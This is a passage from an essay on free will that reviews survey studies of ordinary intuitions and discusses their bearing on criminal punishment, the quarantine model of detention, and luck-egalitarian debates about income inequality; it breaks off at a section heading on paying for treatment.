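Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner ran one of the first surveys, *Surveying Freedom* (2005), with students at Florida State University. In their best-known story, a supercomputer has a complete description of the laws of nature and the state of the world. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, it calculates that he will rob a certain bank at a certain time, and he does. About 76% of the students said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83% said he was to blame.

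Those results favour the compatibilists, but Morris, who had helped to run the survey, later pointed out that it didn't directly ask about retribution. Students who blamed Jeremy might have thought only that blame does some good. Morris suggested asking whether a judge in the afterlife should treat two people differently if the actions of both were determined. He also suggested a version with a mortal judge who must ignore all consequences, in case religious belief affects the answers.

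Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a different result in 2007 with students at the University of Utah. They described Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision, and Universe B, where earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Most students thought our own universe was more like B. When Nichols and Knobe asked in general terms whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. Other students read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house and kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said he was fully morally responsible.

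Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill was distorting people's judgement. They asked about two more crimes in a deterministic universe, and 64% of people held a rapist fully responsible, but only 23% held a man who cheated on his taxes fully responsible. If emotion explains the difference, people's calmer answers to the abstract question might be a better guide to what they believe. But Adam Feltz and Florian Cova later analysed many such studies and found that emotion had only a small effect. Reacting to a specific case can also reveal a belief as well as distort it. Someone who says that lying is always wrong, and then approves of lying to a murderer, may be finding out what they really think.

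Dylan Murray and Nahmias proposed that the abstract answers rest on a misunderstanding of determinism. They asked people whether, in a deterministic universe, what someone wants, believes or decides has no effect on what they end up doing. Determinism doesn't imply this, since a thief's decision can be one of the causes of the theft. But most people who denied that anyone in such a universe could be free or responsible also agreed that wants, beliefs or decisions had no effect there. Most of those who avoided this mistake thought people could still be free and responsible. Murray and Nahmias concluded that many apparent incompatibilists deny freedom and responsibility because they take determinism to mean that causes bypass a person's mind.

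This would help a deflationist a good deal, because Yudkowsky's explanation corrects that picture. But the correlation between the two answers doesn't show which one leads to the other. David Rose and Nichols argued that people may say decisions have no effect in a deterministic universe because they have already concluded that nobody there really makes decisions. If so, the answer about decisions expresses their incompatibilism and can't explain it away.

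Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages (2019). Participants tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he couldn't have done otherwise or wasn't the ultimate source of what he did. But American, European and Middle Eastern participants attributed more free will and more blame to people who were the ultimate source of their actions, while this made little difference to participants in South and East Asia. Across cultures, people who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers on a test were more likely to think that determinism rules out free will. This is some evidence against the view that incompatibilism comes mainly from careless thinking, although someone can resist a trick question and still misread a story about determinism.

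### Where the evidence stands

*Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 36 psychological studies with 10,176 participants. People mostly described free will as the ability to make choices that fit their desires, without coercion and reasonably free from other constraints. For example, when researchers asked 180 American undergraduates what it means to have free will, 65% mentioned choice, 33% mentioned doing what one wants and 29% mentioned freedom from constraints. Hardly any philosophers in the debate deny that people can make such choices.

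The review is inconclusive on determinism. In one study, 630 people on the streets of Istanbul tended to treat free will as compatible with determinism. In another, 86% of 900 Americans and 92% of 900 Singaporeans agreed with both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will. Many people may never have had to choose between the two. About four in five participants in that study also thought that free will requires an immaterial soul, which none of the deflationary accounts includes. But other experiments suggest that a soul matters to people mainly because they think it lets someone make conscious decisions.

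The clearest results are about manipulation. Nahmias and colleagues told American undergraduates, in three studies with 223, 185 and 180 participants, about technology that could read people's brains. Participants attributed less free will to someone when scientists manipulated that person's behaviour, but not when scientists could only predict it. In a smaller study of 44 students, 86% said a person had free will when neuroscientists predicted a choice, and 23% said so when neuroscientists manipulated it. This fits Dennett's claim that people worry about other agents controlling them, not about their behaviour having causes. It doesn't refute Pereboom, who expects people to start out with these reactions and uses examples of manipulation to make them see ordinary causes differently.

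The review has limitations that are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Its search ended in October 2020, and one student did most of the study selection. It left out experimental philosophy, the field that includes Nichols and Knobe's study, so it is weakest on the question that divides compatibilists from incompatibilists. Of the 33 studies whose country Lam and Yeung could identify, 29 used participants from the United States. Researchers have kept disagreeing since the search ended. List cites a 2025 paper by Carstensen and colleagues titled *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*.

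People may also not connect free will with punishment as closely as Morris thinks. In the preprint *People Are Not Sure What Free Will is*, participants attributed less free will to people who behaved immorally than to people who did something neutral, but were slightly keener to punish those who behaved immorally. Participants' general belief in free will also had little relation to how much they wanted to punish. If this result holds up, an ordinary person who says that the thief had free will may not be saying much about what the thief deserves.

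### What ordinary usage can settle

Surveys can test some philosophers' claims. Ayer thought he had explained what people mean when they say that someone could have acted otherwise, and he would be wrong if they usually mean something more. Vargas, who wants to revise the concept, would expect some of people's beliefs about free will to be false. Usage also affects how people understand public statements. If most people hear "nobody has free will" as "nobody's choices make any difference", a sceptic who says it to a newspaper will mislead its readers.

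Finding out what "free will" means doesn't tell us whether anyone deserves to suffer. Balaguer, in *Free will as an open scientific problem*, says that we can study how people make decisions using new terms that we define ourselves, such as "Humean freedom" and "L-freedom". Chalmers makes a similar proposal. Let freedom₁ be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Suppose a perfect survey found that "free will" means freedom₁. The retributivist and Caruso could both accept this and would still disagree about whether having freedom₁ is enough to deserve punishment.

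Chalmers allows one modest inference from how people use a term to what is valuable. If people value free will, and "free will" means freedom₁, then they value freedom₁, which is some evidence that it is valuable. This would support Dennett's claim that ordinary abilities are worth wanting. The evidence is weaker if people accept both definitions, because it is unclear which kind of freedom they value. People can also value an ability without thinking that those who misuse it deserve to suffer.

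Turner, who also worked on the 2005 survey, gives usage a larger role. He defends the idea that words mean whatever an ideal interpreter would take them to mean, which makes it likely that "free will" refers to something people have. Van Inwagen had objected to arguments of this kind with a story in which Martians secretly control every human decision. People in the story would call their ordinary choices free, and van Inwagen thinks they would be mistaken. Turner replies that an objection like this would also undermine the natural answer to someone who says physics has shown that tables aren't solid, which is that tables are solid and we have learned from physics what their solidity consists in. If Turner is right, it would be misleading to say that people lack free will, but a sceptic could accept this and still deny that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense.

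Even a purely verbal dispute can have practical effects, as in Chalmers's examples of what counts as murder in court or as torture in politics. Caruso worries that talk of free will and desert encourages people to blame the poor for their poverty and victims for what others did to them. Dennett agrees that many people wrongly hold such beliefs, but wants to reform the idea of desert instead of dropping it. Chalmers's test can't settle which proposal is better, because Dennett and Caruso could agree on everything the thief was able to do and still expect different results from telling the public that he deserved his sentence.

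## What each position permits in punishment

How much retributivists, deflationists and sceptics disagree about punishment depends on the offender. Suppose Dean burgled a house last month and will very probably burgle more. Frank burgled a similar house on the same night, but an accident has since paralysed him, so he no longer poses any risk. Victor has committed no crime, but people who know him have good reason to think he will seriously hurt somebody.

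| | Dean, likely to reoffend | Frank, no longer a risk | Victor, dangerous but no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retributivist | A sentence in proportion to the burglary | The same sentence as Dean | No punishment |
| Deflationist who keeps desert | The sentence in the rules that work best overall | Usually the same sentence | No punishment |
| Deflationist who drops desert | Whatever does the most good | Only as much as deters other burglars | Detention, if it prevents enough harm |
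| Sceptic (Pereboom and Caruso) | The least restriction that keeps people safe | No detention, but perhaps a penalty to deter others | Detention, if the threat is grave and clear |

A retributivist need not be harsh. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* (2026) points out that desert limits punishment as well as justifying it, because the sentence must be proportionate to the wrong. Forward-looking reasons can support severe restrictions if only detention would prevent future harm. So if Dean's burglary deserves one year in prison, a strict retributivist must release him after a year even if he plans more burglaries, while someone who rejects desert as a basis for punishment might keep him longer to prevent them.

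A retributivist and Dennett would both deny that Victor deserves punishment, but both can still let the state detain him. Dennett accepts locking up a madman for public safety. Detaining Victor therefore requires a reason other than desert, and sceptics have worked out such a reason in the most detail.

### Why neuroscience might change the law without refuting it

In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), the Princeton psychologists Greene and Cohen predicted that the public would gradually give up retributivism. They agreed with Morse that brain science doesn't threaten legal doctrine, because legal responsibility requires only a general capacity for rational behaviour. To threaten that doctrine, science would have to show that people in general aren't even minimally rational, and it shows no sign of doing so. But the law also depends on people finding its verdicts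 fair. Greene and Cohen argued that ordinary ideas of fairness depend on libertarian free will, and that neuroscience will make this belief hard to keep.

Morse thinks people are wrong to treat a cause as an excuse. Greene and Cohen think this mistake reveals what people really care about, which is whether the crime was due to "him" or to something else, such as his genes or his brain. Even experts talk as if a person's will were separate from his brain, though it isn't. Jonathan Pincus, who studied crime and the brain, compared the will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra, so that a bad performance could be the orchestra's fault.

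Greene and Cohen also imagined a man called Mr Puppet. Scientists chose all his genes and scripted every important event in his life so that he would commit a murder, and he did. He is as rational as other murderers, so the law would convict him. Greene and Cohen found this intuitively unfair. They argued that the scientists' intentions make no difference, and that other people have no more control over their genes and environment than Mr Puppet has over his.

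This argument resembles Pereboom's about Professor Plum and faces the same replies. In surveys by Nahmias and colleagues, manipulation troubled people but mere prediction didn't. People may therefore sympathize with Mr Puppet because scientists manipulated him, rather than because his actions had causes.

Greene and Cohen argue that neuroscience matters because everything that influences behaviour works through the brain. They imagined a film of someone's brain choosing between soup and salad, with the neurons for soup in red and for salad in blue. The viewer can slow it down to the moment when the blue neurons win. They expected jurors who grew up with such films to lose interest in whether a killer could really have done otherwise. This psychological prediction could easily fail, because a viewer who agrees with Yudkowsky might say that the film shows how the person chose the salad.

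Greene and Cohen wanted courts to punish only for the good effects of punishment. Such courts would still excuse people whom threats can't deter, including young children and some people with mental illness. Greene and Cohen accepted that people may never stop feeling retributive in daily life. They compared this with geometry. Nobody needs to know that space is curved to find their way around a supermarket, but people planning a space launch can use the correct theory, however unnatural it feels. Legislators could similarly set their retributive feelings aside when they write criminal law. This is a good answer to P. F. Strawson's claim that we can't give up such attitudes, since legislators could still have them in daily life.

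Greene and Cohen hoped that dropping desert would make punishment more humane. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, a review, reports that Morse and Adina Roskies doubt it would lead to softer sentences. Greene and Cohen responded to an extreme version of this worry, the death penalty for parking offences, by saying that everyone would live in terror of bureaucratic errors. But hardly anybody would be terrified if courts added three years to Dean's sentence, so that answer gives him little protection.

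American law has given desert a larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the American Law Institute revised its Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law, to make desert the dominant principle in sentencing. The Supreme Court has identified retribution as the "primary justification for the death penalty". Neither settles whether desert requires libertarian free will. Chief Justice Burger addressed the issue more directly in a 1978 remark about determinism, as did the House of Lords in a 2007 remark about free will.

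### When doubt is enough

A judge could reject free-will scepticism and still have a problem with retribution. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, argues roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to harm someone seriously unless the justification meets a high standard of certainty.
2. Prison harms people seriously.
3. The retributive justification for prison assumes that people have the free will that basic desert requires, and this assumption faces serious, unanswered objections.
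4. So it is wrong to imprison people on retributive grounds.

The philosopher Benjamin Vilhauer thinks people may well have free will, but he still accepts the limits on punishment that follow from denying it. In *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, he says that anyone who is unsure about free will should accept the same limits, because people deserve the benefit of the doubt.

Criminal courts already demand proof beyond reasonable doubt that Dean was the burglar. Suppose a court is 99% sure that he was, but only 60% sure that ordinary control is enough for basic desert. It should then be about 59% sure that he deserves to suffer (0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594), which is well below the confidence any court would need to convict him of the burglary.

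A retributivist might reply that letting the guilty go unpunished is also wrong, so doubt about whether people deserve punishment is a reason for caution about sparing them as well as punishing them. But criminal law treats wrongful punishment as the worse mistake, since courts acquit many people who are probably guilty. A more worrying reply is that moral philosophy rarely makes anyone 99% sure of anything, so the same standard might forbid prison on every theory.

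Some philosophers who believe in retribution accept part of the argument. Nichols thinks retributive norms can justify small penalties for people who cheat at games, but not prison or execution. McKenna defends what he calls "wimpy retributivism", the view that wrongdoers deserve some harm but that we should limit punishment out of doubt and compassion. Pereboom expects this view to lead to a practice quite close to the one he recommends.

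### The quarantine model

Pereboom agrees that the state must protect people from burglars like Dean. He appeals to the right of self-defence, which doesn't depend on whether the attacker deserves to be hurt. If an intruder clearly means to kill you, you may knock him out. Once you have tied him up, you may no longer hit him, because self-defence justifies only the least harm that will keep people safe. Pereboom thinks an offender in custody is like the tied-up intruder, so the state may hold him while he is dangerous but may not make him suffer more than that requires.

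The philosopher Daniel Farrell used self-defence to justify punishment. He argued that if you may threaten a potential attacker with a certain harm, you may carry out the threat once he attacks, and the state can do this on your behalf. Pereboom replies that such threats make sense where there are no police, but that carrying them out against a captive protects nobody from the attack that has already happened.

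He models the treatment of criminals on quarantine. A state may isolate a child who was born with a deadly contagious virus, though she is in no way responsible for it. It may therefore isolate a serial killer even if nobody is responsible in the basic sense. Mild diseases don't justify quarantine, so the state may have to settle for monitoring people who commit minor crimes. It should also try to reform the people it detains, as doctors try to cure patients in quarantine. Dean might have to wear an ankle monitor and get treatment for a drug habit, and the state could detain him only if burglary is a serious enough threat and nothing milder works.

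Caruso adds that health services use quarantine only after prevention has failed. Under his public health–quarantine model, the state's first job is to reduce the poverty, homelessness, abuse, bad schooling and untreated mental illness that lead people into crime. Pereboom cites a New Zealand study of 442 men on the effects of a gene that affects brain chemistry. Of the severely abused men with one variant of the gene, 85% developed some form of antisocial behaviour, whereas men with the other variant rarely became aggressive or criminal, even if severely abused. Only 33 men in the study had suffered severe abuse, so the percentage is imprecise. But if abuse contributes to violence in this way, preventing it would prevent some crimes without detaining anybody.

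### Using offenders to deter others

Prevention of this kind won't do much about embezzlers or people who manipulate financial markets, because most of them are neither poor nor badly educated. They calculate whether a crime is worth the risk. If the state publicly detains dangerous people, that will also deter some others. Pereboom calls this deterrence "free" because the state would have detained the dangerous people anyway. He doubts that it is enough, but Caruso disagrees.

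Pereboom would let the state impose a somewhat harsher penalty than protection from the offender requires, if this deters many more people or costs much less. In his example, an ankle bracelet would stop a shoplifter from stealing again. But the police catch few shoplifters, so the threat of a bracelet may not deter other people, while a substantial fine might. The penalty must still leave the offender able to live a reasonably flourishing life, which allows fines and prison terms of a few months, but not long terms or executions. Such a penalty may even be kinder, since an insider trader, for instance, might prefer a large fine to a lifelong ban from her profession.

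The usual objection to harming one person to influence others is that it uses him merely as a means. The philosopher Dana Nelkin would answer that offenders deserve the harm, but a sceptic can't say that. Pereboom answers that the state doesn't use someone *merely* as a means if it also helps him develop his abilities and relationships. He thinks a month in prison with classes and support after release might meet that test, while a life sentence in an American maximum-security prison clearly doesn't.

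He also borrows an argument from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros about what wrongdoers owe. If Alice and Bob tear down part of Zoë's garden fence, it seems fair to make them rebuild it rather than ask innocent neighbours to help, even if nobody deserves anything. Similarly, burglars make an expensive system of protection necessary, so they may owe something towards it. The argument works better for fines than for prison. A fine resembles mending the fence, but a month in prison costs the public money, so it can count as repair only if deterring other burglars counts as repair.

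Frank is a difficult case for Pereboom. His rule allows the state to increase a penalty that already protects people from the offender, but nobody needs protection from Frank. Yet Pereboom suggests fines, and perhaps short prison terms, for a man who kills his wife and is no danger to anyone else. To justify penalising either man, Pereboom seems to have to rely entirely on the argument about what wrongdoers owe.

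### Detaining people who have done nothing

Critics including Smilansky, Michael Corrado and John Lemos object that the quarantine model would let the state detain people like Victor. Predicting violence is hard, and even a good test would flag many harmless people. In a town of 10,000 with 100 dangerous people, a test that is right for 90% of dangerous people and 90% of harmless ones would flag 90 dangerous people and 990 harmless ones. About 92% of the people flagged would be harmless.

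Pereboom accepts that current brain tests often give false positives. He also accepts Corrado's proposal that before the state detains someone who can respond to reasons, it must show that he currently intends to cause harm. The state therefore could not detain Victor just for having a violent temper, though it might be able to if he planned to kill his neighbour.

Pereboom defends preventive detention with the real case of Prosenjit Poddar, who told his therapist that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tanya Tarasoff. The therapist tried to have Poddar detained, but a supervisor overruled him, and Poddar killed her. The Supreme Court of California later held that the therapist should have warned Tarasoff. Pereboom thinks Tarasoff should not have had to protect herself from a man who plainly intended to kill her, and that the state should have been able to detain him. Many people who dislike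 preventive detention would probably agree about Poddar.

Smilansky thinks retributivism protects people like Victor better, because it forbids punishing anyone who has done nothing wrong. Pereboom replies that everyone accepts harming undeserving people in emergencies. The police may kill a man who is about to shoot children in a school if they can't stop him any other way, even if somebody has secretly drugged him. This shows innocence isn't an absolute protection. But it may still be a strong one, and a forecast about what Victor will do next year isn't an emergency.

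The quarantine model also gives some guilty people less protection than a fixed sentence would, because it detains offenders until they are no longer dangerous, while a retributive sentence usually has an end date. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, notes that some very dangerous offenders might be detained for life, even with regular chances of parole. Lemos, in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, describes Corrado's rival "corrections" model, which also assumes that nobody deserves punishment but is meant to avoid what Corrado sees as the flaws in quarantine.

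### Applying the argument from doubt to quarantine

If serious harm needs a very secure justification, decades of quarantine should need one too. Caruso disagrees. He says the state detains people to protect the public, and that it foresees the harm to them but doesn't intend it.

Shaw agrees that quarantine isn't punishment but thinks it should have to meet the same standard. Otherwise a retributivist would need near certainty to justify a small fine, while Caruso could justify locking someone up for decades with a weaker argument. Losing one's liberty is also a harm in itself, so a judge who intends to take away someone's liberty intends to harm them. Caruso still wants courts to require proof beyond reasonable doubt that Dean committed the burglary, and Shaw asks why they should if mild, well-meant detention needs less certainty.

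These objections seem right, but they don't defeat the model. Shaw herself thinks the model can probably meet the higher standard. Meeting it doesn't require certainty that an offender would have done harm. If pressing a button had a 10% chance of destroying the world, we could be quite sure it was right to stop people pressing it. The right of self-defence is also much less controversial than any theory of basic desert. So the case for detaining a man like Poddar is fairly secure, but that security doesn't extend to detaining someone based on a brain scan.

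### Smilansky's hotel

In *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011), Smilansky argues that sceptics can't run a prison without defeating their own purposes. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Society has to keep dangerous offenders away from other people.
2. According to sceptics, the offenders don't deserve this, so society wrongs them for everybody else's benefit.
3. Society therefore owes them compensation, and because losing one's freedom is so bad, the compensation must be lavish.
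4. Lavish prisons won't deter people, and may even tempt them to commit crimes.

Smilansky calls the result "funishment". Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed the article for Jotwell and found it convincing, quotes his view that the prisons would have to resemble "five-star hotels" and that "no effort and no expense should be spared". Law-abiding people would have to pay for these prisons and would also suffer more crime.

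Levy and Pereboom replied that decent accommodation and help with reform would be enough. In *Pereboom on Punishment* (2017), Smilansky answered that even moving towards funishment would considerably weaken deterrence. Pereboom points to Norway, where prisons are, in his comparison, like two-star hotels, and rates of crime and reoffending are much lower than in the United States, though he admits that the reasons are complex. The comparison makes it hard to believe that comfortable prisons always lead to a lot of crime, but it doesn't show that Norway's prisons explain its lower crime rate.

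Evidence about Norway also can't show that society owes prisoners any less. Smilansky thinks justice requires treating everyone as innocent until their free actions make them guilty, so if nobody can become guilty, prisoners keep the same claims as everyone else. This seems too demanding. If you tie up an intruder, you don't have to make the experience pleasant for him, even if he doesn't deserve, in the basic sense, to be tied up. Pereboom accepts that harming offenders is unjust in one way because they don't deserve it, but thinks the right of self-defence can still justify it.

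Vilhauer notes that real quarantine has a similar problem. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, some commentators suggested paying people a substantial sum to stay in quarantine. If the payments were high enough, very poor people might expose themselves to Ebola to get them. So even a health service can't always compensate people fully, and it has to justify keeping quarantine unpleasant enough to deter people from exposing themselves deliberately.

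Vilhauer finds that justification in Rawls's social contract, in which people choose institutions without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be either a burglar or a householder would presumably want humane prisons, but not prisons so pleasant that burglary became common. This seems a better answer than the evidence about Norway, because it explains why compensation need not make detention painless.

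### Respect for offenders as agents

Quarantine may also seem insulting. A state that compares Dean to someone with a virus seems to take the objective attitude towards him, managing him as a hazard instead of taking his choices seriously, which Smilansky thinks respect requires.

Pereboom can answer that the state may still reason with Dean and protest at what he did, as Nina could with Carl. Vilhauer adds that people deserve some kinds of respect as persons, whatever they have done. So a sceptic doesn't have to treat Dean like a dangerous animal.

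But Dean might still prefer a year in prison that leaves his character alone to a programme that tries to change it until officials are satisfied. Pereboom lists non-invasive brain stimulation among the rehabilitation methods that might help, and Shaw warns that medical treatment of offenders can interfere with their rights over their own bodies and minds. The state could require Dean's consent, but he might agree to almost anything if refusing meant staying locked up.

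### Would milder punishment prevent as much crime?

All the forward-looking positions depend on what prison achieves. In *Less Blame, Less Crime?*, Levy argues that rich countries could punish far less and be just as safe. American governments spent about $75 billion on prisons and other corrections in 2008, and more than 1.5 million people were in prison at the end of 2011. The United States imprisoned 756 people per 100,000, compared with a median of 95 in Southern and Western Europe. These figures are well over a decade old and may not describe the present system.

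Levy thinks long sentences add little deterrence. Doubling a sentence from one year to two does much less than double its deterrent effect. Quick and certain punishment works better than long punishment. Suppose the police catch 10 of every 100 burglars and courts give each of them 24 months in prison, for a total of 240 months. If the police caught 40 and courts gave each of them 6 months, the total would be the same. If Levy is right, the second policy would deter more burglars, and it would need fewer prison places as burglary fell. Shorter sentences might also help make punishment more certain, because offenders are less likely to appeal against them.

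Levy also thinks people respond more to rewards than to threats, and most to both together. The state might therefore offer Dean training, a job or treatment for addiction, and threaten him with a short spell in prison if he keeps burgling. Retributivists might object to rewarding a burglar, but a deflationist who gives up the idea of desert could have no objection in principle.

Levy calls the criminological evidence mixed and hard to interpret, yet says there is "no doubt at all" that much milder punishment would give better results for everyone. The evidence is as mixed as he says, so it does not justify that certainty. Long sentences also affect crime in ways other than deterrence. If Dean burgles ten houses a year when he is free, a second year in prison prevents ten burglaries even if it deters nobody. But if he loses his contacts with honest employers during that extra year, and so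 burgles two more houses a year for the next six years than he otherwise would have, the extra year causes twelve. Whether to keep him for the second year depends largely on how longer sentences affect reoffending, which a court cannot work out from his guilt or his lack of free will.

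## Inequality, welfare and responsibility for one's health

Someone who thinks Dean doesn't deserve to suffer for his burglary may wonder whether a surgeon deserves her salary. She didn't choose her intelligence or the parents who made her do her homework, just as Dean didn't choose what made him a burglar. Rawls used facts like these in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue that a just society need not distribute income according to what people deserve, but he didn't draw the same conclusion about punishment.

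### Rawls on talent and effort

Rawls thought nearly everybody agrees, on reflection, that nobody deserves to start life with more talent or richer parents than other people. He argued that even the character that lets a talented person work hard to develop his gifts depends largely on "fortunate family and social circumstances for which he can claim no credit" (quoted in Greenblum, *Distributive and Retributive Desert in Rawls*). Rawls also rejected paying people according to their effort, because gifted people are more likely to try hard and he saw no way to work out how much of their effort comes from that good fortune.

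Rawls's view still allows surgeons to earn more than cleaners. Under his difference principle, inequalities are just if they benefit the worst-off, perhaps by attracting people into jobs that need long training. Once a just society has announced that surgeons will earn more, someone who trains on that understanding is entitled to the money. Because this entitlement depends on the rules, it can't be a reason for choosing them, and the same is true of desert on Dennett's account.

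Robert Nozick, a political libertarian, objected that people can deserve things without deserving everything that made them deserving. Michael Sandel added that if Rawls denies this, he must also deny that criminals deserve punishment, since nobody deserves a bad character either. Rawls's position would then be close to Galen Strawson's Basic Argument.

Greenblum replies that Rawls claims only that nobody deserves to be more gifted than others, so gifted people can't demand a system that favours their gifts. This claim leaves open whether our choices have causes and whether we may praise and blame each other. Matravers, in *Mad, Bad, or Faulty*, also warns against reading Rawls as an incompatibilist, because that kind of incompatibilism would rule out praising anyone for generosity or hard work.

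Greenblum and Matravers are probably right about what Rawls meant. His point that nobody can separate effort from good fortune needs no theory of free will, but his remark about character is harder to defend without one. A compatibilist who blames the shop assistant despite his upbringing can also credit a diligent student despite hers. To resist this, Rawls must either demand ultimate control or give some other reason to treat pay differently from blame.

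### Why punishment might be different

Rawls thought he had a reason to treat punishment and pay differently. He argued that criminal law enforces duties people would have even without it, such as the duty not to injure each other, so in a just society the people it punishes have normally done something wrong. Unequal pay is meant to cover the cost of training and draw people to where society needs them, not to reward virtue.

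The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended Rawls on this point. He conceded that Rawls's remark about character may have been "too strong for his own purposes", and relied instead on a contrast that Hurka (2014) summarises in *Desert*. What someone deserves depends only on facts about that person, whereas a fair share of resources depends on facts about other people too. A surgeon can achieve little without nurses. The value of her work depends on how many other people can operate and what patients need, and paying her more leaves less for others. Scheffler thinks punishment is different because it responds to what one person did.

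Matravers gives the example of a society that grows too much food and pays farmers to leave their land idle. A hard-working farmer who kept ploughing could fairly end up with less than a neighbour who stopped.

This is a good reason to doubt that desert alone could determine anyone's salary. The claim about punishment is weaker, because fairness in punishment also depends on how others are treated. If Dean got a year in prison and Frank got a small fine for the same burglary, Dean could reasonably complain even if a year was no more than he deserved. The contrast also doesn't show that anybody deserves punishment. According to Matravers, Scheffler wanted to show only that Rawls's arguments about income need not apply to punishment.

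Matravers thinks some of them do apply. Rawls said that in a just society people "agree to share one another's fate". Being blind is bad luck, but it is unjust for society to refuse to adapt its institutions to blind people. Matravers suggests that a quick temper is a similar handicap in a peaceful society, though perhaps not in one at war. If so, justice may require the criminal law to make some allowance for it. He reaches this conclusion without denying that people can be responsible for what they do. Greenblum goes further and argues that Rawls should reject desert as a basis for punishment as well as for pay. That would fit Rawls's earlier essay on rules, in which legislators justify punishment by its benefits.

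### How much of a gap may stand

Luck egalitarians give choice a larger role than Rawls did. They hold that inequalities due to luck are unjust, while those due to people's own choices are acceptable. G. A. Cohen, one of the view's best-known defenders, thought it let egalitarians use the anti-egalitarian right's most powerful idea, that people should bear the consequences of their choices. He accepted that this might leave political philosophers "up to our necks in the free will problem", and called that "just tough luck".

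Suppose Priya works 2,400 hours a year at £25 an hour and earns £60,000, while Tom works 2,000 hours at £20 an hour and earns £40,000. Half of the £20,000 gap is due to effort, because Priya's extra 400 hours bring in £10,000. The other half comes from her higher wage, which she owes to a natural talent.

| What responsibility requires | Gap that may stand | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary choice | £10,000 | £55,000 | £45,000 |
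| Ultimate control | None | £50,000 | £50,000 |

For a luck egalitarian, if an ordinary choice is enough for responsibility, the state should move £5,000 from Priya to Tom to cancel the effect of talent. If responsibility requires ultimate control, Priya's willingness to work long hours is as much a matter of luck as her talent, and the state should move £10,000. The dispute between deflationists and sceptics therefore affects how much redistribution a luck egalitarian should support.

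Cohen hoped to make the problem more manageable by treating choice as a matter of degree. The more relevant information people have when they choose, for instance, the less they can complain about the result. If only 40% of the difference in effort reflected genuine choice, £4,000 of a £10,000 gap could remain. This is sensible if responsibility requires only ordinary choice, since people do differ in how much they know and how much pressure they are under. It doesn't help if responsibility requires ultimate control, because nobody has that to any degree.

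The calculation also has a problem that no theory of free will would solve. Priya's extra hours are worth £10,000 at her own wage but £8,000 at Tom's. Since her talent makes each hour of effort more valuable, there is no single correct way to divide their income gap between effort and talent. Rawls was right to doubt that anyone could put such a scheme into practice.

Equal incomes might not make people equal in a broader sense either, because Priya would still have 400 fewer hours to herself. A sceptic could pay her extra to make up for the lost time without thinking she deserved a reward. Scheffler (2003), in *Distributive Justice and Economic Desert*, argues more generally that a theory can give weight to effort while rejecting distribution according to desert.

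A gap may also have a forward-looking justification. Suppose Priya would cut her hours if she knew their incomes would end up equal, and their combined earnings would fall from £100,000 to £86,000. Tom would then get £43,000, less than the £45,000 he gets with a £10,000 gap. Rawls could allow the gap because it leaves Tom better off. So the sceptic's "none" in the table means only that responsibility can't justify a gap.

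### Attempts to avoid the free-will problem

Ronald Dworkin tried to draw the line so that nobody would have to ask what people had really chosen. He distinguished people's preferences and ambitions from their circumstances, including their talents and disabilities. He argued that society should compensate people for bad circumstances but not for expensive tastes. Priya's readiness to work long hours is an ambition, so on his view society need not correct that part of the gap, whether or not she chose to be ambitious.

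Cohen objected with the example of Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fred can afford his hobby because fishing is cheap, but photography is too expensive for Paul, who can't help hating fishing. On Dworkin's view Paul has no claim to a subsidy, because he could go fishing as easily as Fred, but Cohen thought the state should subsidise his photography. Neither Dworkin nor Cohen would subsidise Louis, who trained himself to need vintage claret and plovers' eggs. Cohen suspected that Dworkin's distinction seems fair only because we tend to assume that people choose their tastes but not their talents.

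A defender of Dworkin can point out that people often don't regard the things they care about as bad luck. Cohen had a good answer to this, which is that Paul may be glad that he loves photography and still think it unlucky that cameras cost so much.

Elizabeth Anderson rejected luck egalitarianism in her 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?* She thought egalitarians should aim to end oppression and let people live together as equals, and that luck egalitarians had lost sight of this. They seemed committed to leaving an uninsured driver to die by the roadside if the crash was his own fault, and they would help other people only on the insulting ground that nature had made them inferior. For Anderson, Tom's income matters because it affects whether he can take part in society as an equal, and the state can find that out without asking whether he could have worked harder.

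Scheffler also thinks equality is mainly about how people relate to each other. He suspects that luck egalitarians can justify giving choice so much weight only if choices have a metaphysical importance that compatibilists deny. *Essays on Responsibility Sensitive Egalitarianism* describes both complaints, that luck egalitarianism leads into a "metaphysical morass" and that it neglects exploitation and domination.

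*The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* points out that the complaint about metaphysics is awkward to combine with the objection that luck egalitarianism conflicts with common moral opinion. Most people rarely think about free will when they think about justice, so a critic who settles the matter by metaphysics is already overriding common opinion. This is a fair reply to critics who use both arguments, but Anderson's positive view of equality needs neither. Her example of the driver does depend on whether we have free will. If responsibility requires ultimate control, the crash was bad luck too, and a luck egalitarian would have to rescue him.

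In *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge* (2003), the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that we can't infer what equality requires, or even that we should want it, from the fact that people aren't responsible for what they have. Suppose Priya and Tom are not responsible for earning £60,000 and £40,000. If the state gives them £50,000 each, they won't be responsible for that either, so an equal split is just as much a matter of luck.

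Egalitarians can answer that equal shares are the right starting point because people matter equally, and that luck is no reason to depart from them. This is reasonable, but it relies on a moral claim about equality that doesn't follow from free-will scepticism. Nozick started instead from the idea that people are entitled to whatever others freely pay them. Someone who agrees with him could let Priya keep the whole £60,000 while accepting that she deserves none of it.

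### Who should pay for treatment

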